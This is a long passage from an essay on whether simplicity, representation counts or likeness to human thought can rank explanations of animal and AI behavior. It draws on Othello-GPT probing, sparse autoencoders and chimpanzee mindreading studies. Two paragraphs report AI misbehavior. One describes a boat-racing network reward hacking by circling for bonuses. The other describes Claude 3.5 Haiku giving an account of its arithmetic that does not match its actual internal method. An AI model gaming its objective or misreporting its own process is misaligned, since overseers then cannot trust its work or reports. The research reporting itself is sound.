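A function that is ten bits simpler is thus about a thousand times as probable before any training. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows as about 2^*K*, so picking functions uniformly at random would almost always give a complex one. The random networks' bias toward simple functions cancels this growth, so they produced functions of low and high complexity about equally often.

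Mingard and colleagues then tested whether the bias helps networks learn. They weakened it in some networks by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range, then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 strings and tested them on the other 64. When the correct function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias made far more mistakes. For these networks, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this bias was too weak to make up for the number of complex functions. When the correct function was very complex, both kinds of network did poorly.

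The researchers also predicted how complex the functions that networks learned would be. For each level of complexity, they multiplied its probability in untrained networks by how well functions at that level could fit the data. The predictions were quite accurate. Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR10 showed a similar pattern, though the researchers had to use a different measure of complexity and couldn't calculate everything they had for the small functions.

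The result covers only classification, and Mingard and colleagues expect training to add other biases, which may matter more in large language models. Simplicity helps only when the data are simple. Earlier work that they build on gives the formula as an upper limit on a function's probability, so complex functions are always improbable, but a simple function may be improbable too. Parity might be one such simple function, which would help explain why the transformers that Shaw and colleagues trained did not find it.

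For Morgan's canon, the main limit is that the bias favors simple functions, and a function only maps inputs to outputs. If two proposed mechanisms would give the same answer to every possible input, they compute the same function, so the bias can't favor either. If they agree on the tests so far but would differ on others, the bias is a reason to bet on the simpler function. This supports a preference of the kind Morgan wanted, but the explanation with the simpler pattern of answers need not be the one that credits the model with less.

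### Which words come free?

The ranking of two explanations can depend on which terms the language treats as primitive, meaning usable without definition. Suppose a chatbot uses shorter words with some users. One explanation is that it believes these users are children and adapts to them. The other lists cues, such as spelling mistakes and mentions of homework, and the effect of each on the chatbot's word choice.

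If "belief" is a primitive, the first explanation might take 100 bits and the list of cues 600. But in a language that has only words for numbers and operations on them, the first explanation would have to define belief, including how beliefs arise from evidence and combine with goals to produce behavior. If that definition took 10,000 bits, the list of cues would be much shorter than the first explanation.

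The invariance theorem allows for this, since its constant includes the length of the definition. An investigator has to state the definition only once, so its length matters less as the number of behaviors grows. If explaining each behavior by belief saves 500 bits, the total saving matches the length of the definition after 20 behaviors. This seems a reasonable argument for psychological vocabulary where it applies to many things a system does. But investigators usually use Morgan's canon to interpret a single experiment, where the choice of primitives can decide which explanation is shorter.

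One could try to avoid an arbitrary choice by using the network's own primitives. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) points out that a learning system can have built-in knowledge that makes some descriptions shorter for it than for another system. The prequential code reflects this by giving a pattern a shorter description if the network learns it from fewer examples. Two investigators who used the same network and training procedure would get the same number. However, the number would partly measure how easily the network learns a pattern, which shows little about what the trained network does.

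### Programs too slow to run

Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run. A program for perfect chess can be very short, because it only has to try every possible continuation and choose the move with the best guaranteed result. "It plays perfectly by looking at every possible game" is therefore a short explanation of a strong chess program, but it can't be the right one, because no computer could ever finish that search.

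The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time. If a program *p* has a length of |*p*| bits and takes *t* steps to print *x*, the Levin complexity of *x* is the smallest possible value of

|*p*| + log₂ *t*

Doubling the running time adds one bit to a program's score, so taking a million steps adds about 20 bits. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this score can in principle be calculated, because a search can abandon any program that has run too long to beat the best score so far.

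The penalty is mild, though. Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess. The penalty for a program that took one step for each would be only about 400 bits, so the program would still count as far simpler than a neural network that plays well and takes millions of bits to describe. A firm limit on running time makes more sense for explaining a real system. A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so an explanation that requires much more than this is false, however short it is.

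Finzi and colleagues use a firm limit of this kind when they define epiplexity, a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computation can find in data. They consider only programs that run within a time limit *T* and choose the one that gives the data the shortest two-part code. Epiplexity is the length of that program. The remaining bits, which specify the data given the program, measure how random the data look to that observer.

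A computer can produce a long list of pseudorandom numbers from a short seed with a short, fast program, so the list has low Kolmogorov complexity and low Levin complexity. But if the generator is good, no observer without the seed can find the pattern in a feasible amount of time. To such an observer, the list is almost entirely random, with almost no structure to learn.

Finzi and colleagues also trained networks on cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each on or off, where a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbors. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits are enough to specify a rule. The networks had to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Their progress differed across three rules, even though all three have descriptions of the same length. They quickly mastered a rule that gives a repeating pattern, made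 no progress on one that gives apparent chaos, and improved slowly on a third, called rule 54, where they kept finding more structure.

In another experiment with rule 54, the amount of computation changed which description was shortest. Networks with little computation had to predict the final row directly. They apparently learned to recognize shapes that travel along the row and to predict their collisions, which takes a long description. Above a certain amount of computation, networks that wrote out the intermediate rows did better, and the estimated description suddenly became much shorter. These networks had probably learned to apply the rule one step at a time. Finzi and colleagues think that such cases are uncommon and that more computation usually reveals more structure in natural data.

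Ranking explanations by length alone is difficult when computation is limited. Applying a rule step by step has a shorter description than knowing how a dozen kinds of shape behave, but a network without enough computation to carry out the steps has to use the method with the longer description. To find the shortest description that could be true, an investigator has to know how much computation the network had.

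### When is the shortest description the lowest?

Sometimes the shortest description is also the one a psychologist would call lowest. Marty and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. In the training images, the digit's color predicted the answer fairly well. A network could use the color, which is easy to detect, or the shape, which is harder to recognize but more reliable.

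The two-part code predicts that the choice between color and shape depends on the amount of data. Suppose a model that uses color takes 100 bits to describe, plus half an extra bit per image because color is sometimes misleading, while a model that recognizes shapes takes 2,100 bits plus only a tenth of an extra bit per image. With 1,000 images, color gives the shorter total, 600 bits against 2,200, but above 5,000 images, shape does. Marty and colleagues estimated the real code lengths with prequential coding, and the networks changed from one feature to the other in the order that the theory predicts.

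If a network has seen only a few images, "it goes by color" is a shorter explanation than "it recognizes digits" and probably the true one. It also attributes less to the network, so preferring it is close to following Morgan's canon. Here the preference has a justification, but that justification depends on the amount of training data and would not hold for a network that had seen a million images.

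In the same experiment, every image also had a small watermark that could improve the predictions, but only for a network that had memorized many arbitrary patterns. Memorizing them took a longer description than recognizing digits, so the theory predicts that networks will start to use the watermarks only when they have a lot of data. Yet most people would call matching a mark to a stored pattern a lower process than recognizing a handwritten digit.

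With parity, the ranking can change with the length of the strings, even though both processes stay the same. The rule takes 184 bits for strings of any length. A table takes 2ⁿ bits for strings of *n* digits, which is 128 bits for seven digits and 256 for eight. By description length, "it memorized the answers" is therefore the lower explanation of a network that handles all seven-digit strings, but "it counts the 1s" is the lower explanation of one that handles all eight-digit strings. A psychologist would not change the ranking of rote memory and counting because the strings were one digit longer.

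## Can we count the representations an explanation posits?

The rational explanation posits that Tony the dog had a representation of how the latch works, and Morgan's own explanation does not. This suggests ranking explanations as lower the fewer representations they posit. Psychologists have argued over such counts for decades in the dispute about whether chimpanzees are mindreaders, meaning that they attribute states such as seeing, wanting or believing to others.

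### One variable or twenty links

In an experiment that Brian Hare and colleagues published in 2000, a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one faced each other across an enclosure. One piece of food lay in the open and another behind a barrier that hid it from the dominant animal. The low-ranking chimpanzee tended to go for the hidden piece, but it showed no such preference when the barrier was transparent. Hare's group concluded that chimpanzees know what others can and cannot see.

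Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli replied that the chimpanzee only has to represent behavior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024), they accept that the chimpanzee tracks something quite sophisticated, the line from the dominant animal's eyes to the food or the barrier. But they argue that it can predict what the dominant animal will do from that line alone, without any concept of seeing. The same reply applies to any experiment in which an animal has to use observable cues to work out what another sees. This difficulty is known as the logical problem.

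*Chimpanzee minds* (Povinelli and Vonk, 2003) argues that crediting chimpanzees with a theory of mind adds no "explanatory power or economy of expression". A mindreader would have to notice where another individual is facing, infer what it sees, and predict its behavior from that. A behavior reader skips the inference about what the other sees. *Snipping or Editing?* contrasts this argument for removing a variable with the mindreading side's argument that one hypothesis can unify many behaviors.

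The psychologist Andrew Whiten made the second argument precise by counting links. Suppose that five cues show that a competitor can't see some food: a barrier, a turned back, closed eyes, a long distance, or absence when someone hid the food. Suppose these cues affect four responses, such as whether the chimpanzee takes the food and how fast it approaches. If every cue affects every response directly, there are 5 × 4 = 20 links. If the cues all affect one internal state, which then affects the responses, there are only 5 + 4 = 9. A sixth cue would add four links without the shared state, but only one with it. With a single cue and a single response, however, adding the internal state increases the number of links from one to two.

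The nine links also restrict what the animal can do. If cue *i* changes the internal state by *a*ᵢ, and each unit of that state changes response *j* by *b*ⱼ, then the cue changes the response by *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ. So if a turned back has twice the effect of a barrier on one response, it must have twice the effect on all the others. Twenty separate links don't have this restriction, because each can have any strength. Researchers can therefore test for the shared state without assuming that fewer links are better.

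But this pattern doesn't show whether the intervening state is mental. Penn and Povinelli allow that chimpanzees sort situations into abstract classes, and "it has had a clear line of gaze to the food" could connect the cues to the responses just as well as "it has seen the food". Both versions have one intervening state and nine links, so they tie on the count, although Morgan would have ranked the second as psychologically higher.

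Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Cameron Buckner tried to avoid this problem in a 2016 experiment with ravens. The ravens could hear a competitor in the next room but not see it, so they had no gaze to follow, yet they guarded their food when a peephole between the rooms was open. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* describes Whiten's proposal as the closest thing to a criterion that both sides might accept. Some skeptics were still not persuaded.

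Whiten's criterion, as *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly* describes it, requires the animal to link situations that look sufficiently different. It is hard to say how different is sufficient. Buckner, in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, raises a similar objection to Penn and Povinelli, who require a representation of a mental state to vary with that state in a generally reliable way but don't specify how reliably, or across how many situations. An animal might sensibly flee at a sign of anger that is usually a false alarm, because it loses little by running away and could die if it missed a real warning. Whether it represents anger, and so how many representations it has, depends on a threshold that nobody has set.

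### When the data favor the shared state

In *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, Sober uses the Akaike criterion to compare mindreading and behavior-reading explanations of the Hare experiments. His mindreading model has two adjustable parameters: the probability that the chimpanzee takes the food if it believes the dominant animal saw the food, and the probability that it does so if it believes the dominant animal did not. His behavior-reading model has six, a pair for each of three physical circumstances. The larger model fits the data better, but it scores better only if it raises the log-likelihood, ln *L*, by more than 4, one for each extra parameter.

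Suppose each circumstance has 100 trials in which the dominant animal can't see the food and 100 in which it can. If the chimpanzee takes the unseen food 66, 70 and 74 times in the three circumstances, and the seen food 26, 30 and 34 times, the six-parameter behavior-reading model raises ln *L* by only about 1.5, so the mindreading model wins. If it takes the unseen food 60, 70 and 80 times and the seen food 20, 30 and 40 times, the gain is about 9.7, so the behavior-reading model wins.

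Sober concludes that researchers should be reluctant to add a belief about another's mind to a model that already has all the parameters for simpler beliefs. They have no such reason to avoid one that replaces several of those parameters, because whether the belief is "higher" makes no difference.

Because nobody can observe what the chimpanzee believes, the comparison requires Sober to assume that the physical circumstances fully determine its belief. This is a strong assumption, but he knows of no way to avoid it. Skeptics could reasonably doubt it, because in earlier experiments by Povinelli and a colleague, chimpanzees begged for food from people with buckets over their heads. A blocked view may therefore not always lead a chimpanzee to believe that another individual can't see.

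Sober's analysis also gives little support to counting representations. He considers a third model, in which each circumstance causes its own belief about the physical situation, and any of these beliefs causes the belief that the other individual can't see. This model has every representation in the behavior-reading model plus one more. But if each belief is certain to follow from its cause, the only adjustable parameters are the two that connect the final belief to action. The third model therefore has more representations but fewer parameters than the behavior-reading model, and the Akaike criterion penalizes parameters rather than representations.

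### The board in Othello-GPT

Researchers can look inside a neural network, so its representations might be easier to count than a chimpanzee's. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the most studied cases, Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color.

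The network was trained to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, each given as a list of squares. It was never shown the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. There are four possible opening moves, and when Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with a particular one, about a quarter of all possible games, the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%. The network can't have done this by memorizing whole games.

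A model that predicts legal moves in a board game might have learned a long list of correlations between moves, or it might represent the board. Someone counting representations would call the first explanation lower, because it posits no representation of the board. By Whiten's count, the board explanation may be more economical, because many sequences of moves lead to the same position, and the position, together with whose turn it is, determines which moves are legal.

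Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board by training probes, small classifiers that read the state of each square from the network's activity. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with an extra layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a probe with an extra layer might be computing the board state itself instead of reading it from the network.

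Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, caution that successful probing also doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues altered the network's activity until the probe's output for one square changed. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activity alone. The method worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. This is strong evidence that the network uses a representation of the board.

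*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) then addressed the worry about the probes by labeling discs "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it was, instead of black or white. With these labels, linear probes could read the board with over 99% accuracy from the middle of the network onward. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models also learned the layout of the board, and that their learned features were very similar.

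### A board or a bag of rules?

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun and two colleagues suggest that the network works out the state of the board by combining many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It gives the wrong answer if B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers have to correct the error.

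The network uses another large set of rules to find the legal moves. The researchers counted 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal, and found 610 neurons that each detect a group of these patterns almost perfectly. They could not rule out that the network also has a single short algorithm.

A commenter on the post questioned whether a mass of local rules is an alternative to an algorithm. A short program that loops over the board to find legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. If a computer ran all the checks at once, as a transformer must within a layer, an observer might see hundreds of unrelated rules. The list of rules could be long even if a few lines of code would generate all of them.

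*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes individual neurons with short decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions about the board. The trees worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, and the rest probably take part in more distributed calculations. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern, the network became worse at predicting moves that were legal because of that pattern. The effect was partial, so other mechanisms must contribute. On Singh and colleagues' account, earlier layers build a representation of the board and neurons in later layers apply rules to it. "It represents the board" and "it follows many local rules" would then both be true, so neither is a lower alternative to the other.

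The answer can depend on how the network was trained. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) discusses work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. This version may accept a move after one sequence and reject it after another, even though both lead to the same board. Whiten's criterion is meant to detect this kind of failure, because the network does not treat different routes to the same position as equivalent. The version trained on random games does much better.

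Cao and colleagues also found that linear probes on that version can distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and can distinguish three kinds of illegal move: moves to an occupied square, moves that trap no discs, and moves out of turn. They leave for future work whether altering the activity these probes read would change what the network does. Until someone tests this, it's unclear whether to count these three kinds of illegality among the things the network represents.

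### How many representations are in one board?

People who agree that Othello-GPT represents the board may still disagree about how many representations that involves. Linear probes use a separate direction in the network's activity for each possible state of each square. With three states (mine, yours and empty) and 64 squares, that makes 192 directions.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that learns a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and each of the 3 states, or 67 lists in all. It also learns how to read from the activity which state goes with which square. Another version represents each square by its row and column, so it needs only 8 + 8 + 3 = 19 lists.

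| What the probe treats as basic | Number of items | Parameters in the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Every state of every square | 192 | 98,304 |
| Squares and states | 67 | 56,582 |
| Rows, columns and states | 19 | 65,670 |

All three probes can read the board almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues also used each probe to alter the network's representation of the board, and the predicted moves changed almost exactly as they should. The researchers could recover the 192 directions from the second probe, so the first description may be a projection of the more structured one. Someone could equally say that the network has a single representation, of the board. The description with the fewest items also isn't the one with the fewest parameters.

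### More features than neurons

For Othello, researchers know what to look for, but nobody has a list of what to look for in a large language model. Counting neurons can't replace that list, because one feature, such as a topic or a grammatical form, is usually spread over many neurons, and one neuron usually contributes to many features. Networks can also represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition.

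For example, suppose a layer passes on only two numbers, which we can draw as a point on a plane. Three features can share this plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, measuring along its direction gives 1 and measuring along the other two gives −½. The next layer can set negative values to zero, which gives the correct value for all three features. If two features are present at strength 1, each measures ½ instead of 1, but this error is rare if the features seldom occur together.

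Superposition also weakens the case that fewer representations are more probable. A network can represent more features without adding neurons, though this causes a little interference, so training need not keep the number of features low.

The usual tool for separating such features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a sum of a few items from a long list. Training penalizes it for inaccurate copies and for using too many items at once. Researchers hope that each item will correspond to one recognizable feature, but they choose the length of the list before training, so they also choose the maximum number of features the autoencoder can return, whether 10,000 or 100,000.

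The results on Othello-GPT are mixed. In 2024, Robert Huben and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders had found only 9 of 180 board features, although linear probes can read nearly the whole board. Cao and colleagues tried eight designs to detect illegal moves, and only some of them helped. Their measure ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time on the raw activity, and about 75% of the time with the best design.

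In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders find a complete list of basic features. They moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones and found that some added information the smaller ones had missed, so the smaller lists were incomplete. They also trained autoencoders on the features of other autoencoders, and many features split into simpler ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". An explanation that cites the Einstein feature could therefore be counted as positing one representation or three.

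Fixing the size doesn't solve the problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Some autoencoder designs were more stable across starting values than others.

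Starting from a whole explanation instead of a list of features might work better. For example, a network could compute the function that gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 by adding the inputs and checking whether the sum is 1, which produces one intermediate result. Or it could check separately whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, which produces two.

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks on logical functions like this one and listed every candidate explanation. Several circuits could each reproduce a network's behavior, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. More than one algorithm could also pass the usual tests, in which researchers alter the activity and check the effect. For networks this small, the researchers could examine everything, so the disagreement did not come from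 a lack of data. (The opposite problem also arises, since one algorithm can be spread over different numbers of neurons.)

### Choosing features by description length

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes using minimum description length to choose among sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder with a longer list of features usually has fewer active at a time, so a preference for few active features favors ever longer lists. Minimum description length counters this because identifying an active feature takes more bits when the list is longer. On handwritten digits, the best features by this measure were pieces of pen strokes, rather than whole memorized digits or tiny fragments.

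The best length still depends on how precise the description has to be. Suppose one autoencoder has 1,024 features, 20 of them active at a time, and another has 65,536 features, 15 of them active. Naming a feature takes 10 bits in the first and 16 in the second. Each active feature also needs some bits for its strength. Leaving aside the bits for the lists themselves, and assuming that the copies are equally good, the totals are:

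| Bits for each strength | 1,024 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 280 | 300 |
| 16 | 520 | 480 |

The shorter list is better with coarse measurements and the longer one with fine measurements, so an investigator can change the best number of features by a factor of 64 without changing the network. Description length also doesn't remove the differences between lists produced from different random starting values, since two lists with little in common can have the same total length.

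In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) divide a network's parameters, rather than its activity, into components. The components must add up to the original parameters and each be as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input. This seems closer to what counting mechanisms requires, because the components are parts of what does the computing. The method recovered the known components of several toy networks, including one with superposition.

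It also required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) acknowledged these problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, where they introduced a more robust successor and tested it on slightly larger networks. Neither method has yet given a stable count for a large language model. Two investigators can get the same number if they agree beforehand on the method, its settings and the random starting values, but they would have no reason to think that different choices would give the same ranking.

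## Is an explanation lower when it is less like human thought?

Many people who argue about AI rank an explanation higher if the process it describes resembles human thought, and lower if it doesn't. By this standard, a model that solves a logic puzzle by the steps a careful student would take has reasoned, while one that gets the same answer in a way no student would recognize has only processed statistics. People seldom state this standard, but it would explain why "pattern matching" sounds dismissive even when nobody has worked out which patterns the model matches.

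Morgan had an evolutionary reason to treat less human processes as lower, but for a neural network "less human" only means "different".

### Three ways to get the comparison wrong

Someone who concludes from a chatbot's apology that it feels guilty is probably anthropomorphizing. De Waal's anthropodenial is the opposite error of refusing in advance to see human-like traits in other animals. In a passage that Buckner quotes, de Waal argues that in a Darwinian framework there is no good reason to avoid a concept merely because it comes from human behavior. That argument relies on animals' kinship with humans, so it doesn't apply to a neural network. Still, the lack of kinship doesn't show what a network can or can't do, and anyone who rules out planning or memory before looking needs some other reason.

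Anthropofabulation, which Buckner named in 2013, is a mistake about the standard of comparison. He explains it by distinguishing three forms of anthropocentrism. The methodological form is testing animals on tasks that people are good at, or tasks taken straight from human psychology, without considering the animal's own abilities and way of life. The evaluative form is counting animals as intelligent or interesting only if they behave like humans. The semantic form is taking a vague psychological word and fixing its meaning at the human level.

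Words like "memory" have borderline cases, just as "bald" does. Buckner suggests that people who have just thought of Patrick Stewart will set a stricter standard for baldness than people who have just thought of Cher. Setting the standard for a mental capacity at the human level can be defensible, and he allows that it may be unavoidable for a capacity that really is unique to humans. The practice becomes anthropofabulation when people themselves rarely meet the standard.

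His main case is the dispute about mindreading in chimpanzees, but memory is a clearer example. Some skeptics deny that animals have episodic memory, the memory of particular past events, because they think it requires consciously replaying the experience. But people reconstruct much of what they remember, and sometimes report the feeling of remembering events that never happened. If episodic memory required a faithful replay, much of human remembering would not count either.

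As a corrective, Buckner proposes Hume's Dictum. David Hume wrote in 1739 that when a hypothesis explains a mental operation common to people and animals, "we must apply the same hypothesis to both". He complained that philosophers explained the mind in terms of thinking that was too refined for children and ordinary adults, let alone animals. Buckner turns this into a rule for choosing criteria. Researchers should be able to apply a criterion fairly to both sides, comparing subjects with similar learning histories and treating the results with equal skepticism. The criterion should also reflect people's typical performance rather than their best. He leaves open how old the people should be. Many animals will meet a standard for understanding other minds set by six-month-olds, but none will meet one set by twenty-year-olds.

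Hume's Dictum applies when researchers decide what would count as memory, and Morgan's canon applies later, when they decide whether an experiment has shown it. The dictum can therefore remove an unfair standard, but it doesn't determine which of two explanations is lower.

### Four complaints about neural networks

Critics of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, often complain that it needs too much data, fails on slightly altered inputs, can't be understood and exploits loopholes in its goals. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), Buckner answers each complaint by asking how people do by the same standard. He argues only that these complaints fail to prove that networks think differently from us, not that networks think as we do. He doesn't cover language.

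AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played over 100 million games against itself, while Lee can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Such comparisons support the complaint that artificial systems need far more data than people do, but Buckner replies that they undercount human experience. People need 10 to 12 images per second to see continuous motion, so ten minutes with a new toy could give an infant 6,000 to 7,200 views of it. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, so Buckner thinks a fair count for the toy might be tens of thousands of examples instead of one.

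This narrows the gap, but successive views of a toy are nearly identical and probably teach less than the same number of different photographs. It narrows the gap less for Go, where Lee would have had to replay each of his games in his head about 2,000 times to match AlphaGo's total. In any case, the amount of data a network needed is a fact about how it learned, and a network that learns slowly can still end up with a sophisticated method.

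Networks can also fail on inputs that look unchanged to us. Researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people saw no difference, but a network that had called it a panda with 57.7% confidence now called it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Buckner's reply draws partly on an experiment in which Zhou and Firestone showed people images that look meaningless but that networks confidently label. When people had to choose from a list of labels, they could predict the network's choice with high accuracy. In an earlier draft, *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, Buckner suggests that critics had been comparing a network's quick impression with a person's considered judgment.

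That doesn't help with the panda, because people can't see the alteration. The other experiment, by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, is more relevant. They trained networks only on deceptive images of this kind, and the networks did well on ordinary photographs. When they removed the features responsible for the deception from the training images, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell. The networks had apparently been using real patterns that people miss. This is a good reply, but anyone who gives it has to accept that networks see differently from us and deny that this is a defect.

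The reply about opacity is the most successful. In experiments on "choice blindness", people choose between options, and the researchers then secretly hand them one they had rejected. Most people readily explain why they chose it. If people can sincerely give false reasons for their choices, asking them isn't a dependable way to learn how they decide. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a similar comparison with the brain when it explains why its researchers look inside models instead of only talking to them. Networks may now be less opaque than people, since nobody can alter a person's mental image of an Othello board as precisely as researchers altered Othello-GPT's. But opacity depends on what investigators know, so it isn't a reason to call a process higher or lower.

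In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, a network learned to circle endlessly and collect bonuses without finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking. Buckner points to people who played Fallout 4 by building and dismantling statues for twelve hours straight, because each one earned a little experience. Nobody concludes that these players misunderstood the game, because they could tell us what it is about and play it properly the next day. Morgan allowed for this kind of independent evidence in 1903, but we have none for the boat network. So when a system exploits a loophole as people do, we can't tell from that alone whether it understands the task.

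### When a failure has another cause

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, extend the discussion to language models by distinguishing performance, how well a system does on a test, from competence, its capacity to do well under fair conditions. A student can pass without competence by cheating, or fail despite having it because of panic. Researchers who study human psychology consider both possibilities, but Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers who study language models mostly consider the possibility of success without competence.

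They call this mistake auxiliary oversight, which means overlooking the possibility that a model failed for some reason other than lacking the competence. One possible reason is an extra demand in the test. A researcher can ask a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, or can check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. The second method often gives better results, because the first also requires the model to judge sentences.

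Another possible reason for failure is too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf tested a model that can repeat its internal steps. They gave it a sentence about making lamps from glow sticks in mason jars, in which the speaker "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few steps the model preferred "jars", but with more steps it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks". A model may also have a competent circuit but still fail because another circuit interferes with it.

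A dispute about grammar shows how much testing conditions can matter. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, tested transformers on sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are ...". The inner verb must agree with "man" and the outer one with "keys". The researchers checked whether each model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would be right half the time.

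The English models were almost perfect on the inner verb when the sentence left out "near the cabinet", and did better than people had in earlier research. When a three-word phrase like this was included, they did worse than chance on that verb if "man" was singular and the other two nouns were plural. People stayed above chance on such sentences in a 2021 study by some of the same researchers. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers process syntax in a more brittle way than humans do.

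Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. He gave Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, several example sentences before each test item. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that Chinchilla then did better than the people, even in the hardest conditions. Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data and found that people seemed to be near chance the first few times they encountered a difficult structure, even after training.

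Chinchilla is much larger than the models in the original study, but size alone probably doesn't explain the result, because GPT-3 is larger still and did no better than chance in the same condition without examples. A more serious worry is that the examples gave Chinchilla a shortcut, such as copying a pattern of singular and plural verbs. Practice could also have given people a shortcut. Lampinen's result therefore removes the evidence that models are worse than people at the task, but it doesn't show that either models or people solve it by building a tree of nested clauses.

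The models also failed in some human-like ways. Like the models, people find the inner verb harder than the outer one. The English models made more errors on singular verbs than on plural ones, which Lakretz and colleagues compare to a bias that psychologists have found in people. If resemblance to human thought made a process higher, these mistakes should have counted slightly in the models' favor, but critics took the poor scores as evidence of a lower process.

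Auxiliary factors could be used to excuse any failure, so someone who blames one should remove it and see whether performance recovers, as Lampinen did. Successes need the same care. Millière and Rathkopf don't count a test as fair if its correct answers happen to be common tokens. GPT-4 probably seemed able to count a list of 30 letters because "30" is a common token.

### How language models add

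Mechanistic chauvinism is the assumption that a model's solution can't be general if its strategy differs substantially from ours, even when the model does as well as people or better. Millière and Rathkopf instead judge competence by how widely a method works, and they illustrate this with addition. A model that had learned a general method would be competent at addition even if no person added that way. In their 2024 preprint of the article, they contrast this with a model that relies on a giant table of memorized sums, which would not be competent because it could not handle new ones.

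Children learn at school to add 36 and 59 from the right. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5, carry 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a different process in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One feature becomes active when the numbers end in 6 and 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. In parallel, other features estimate the sum. If the estimate is 92, the answer must be 95, the closest number ending in 5. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its reply described carrying the 1.

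The school method can be ranked higher than the model's method because it is more general. The model's method works only if its estimate is off by less than 5. For two twenty-digit numbers, that would require extraordinary precision, while the school method would just take more steps. The school method would have this advantage even if no human had ever used it. The model's use of a lookup table is a weaker reason to rank its method lower, because children memorize the same facts and a table of only 100 entries can give the last digit of any sum.

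Another model combines the parts of a number in a stranger way. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes what happens when Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. (Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.) The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It represents each number by its position on several circles, where the position is the remainder after dividing by the size of the circle. It then adds on every circle at once:

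| Size of circle | Position of 8 | Position of 6 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 100 | 8 | 6 | 14 |

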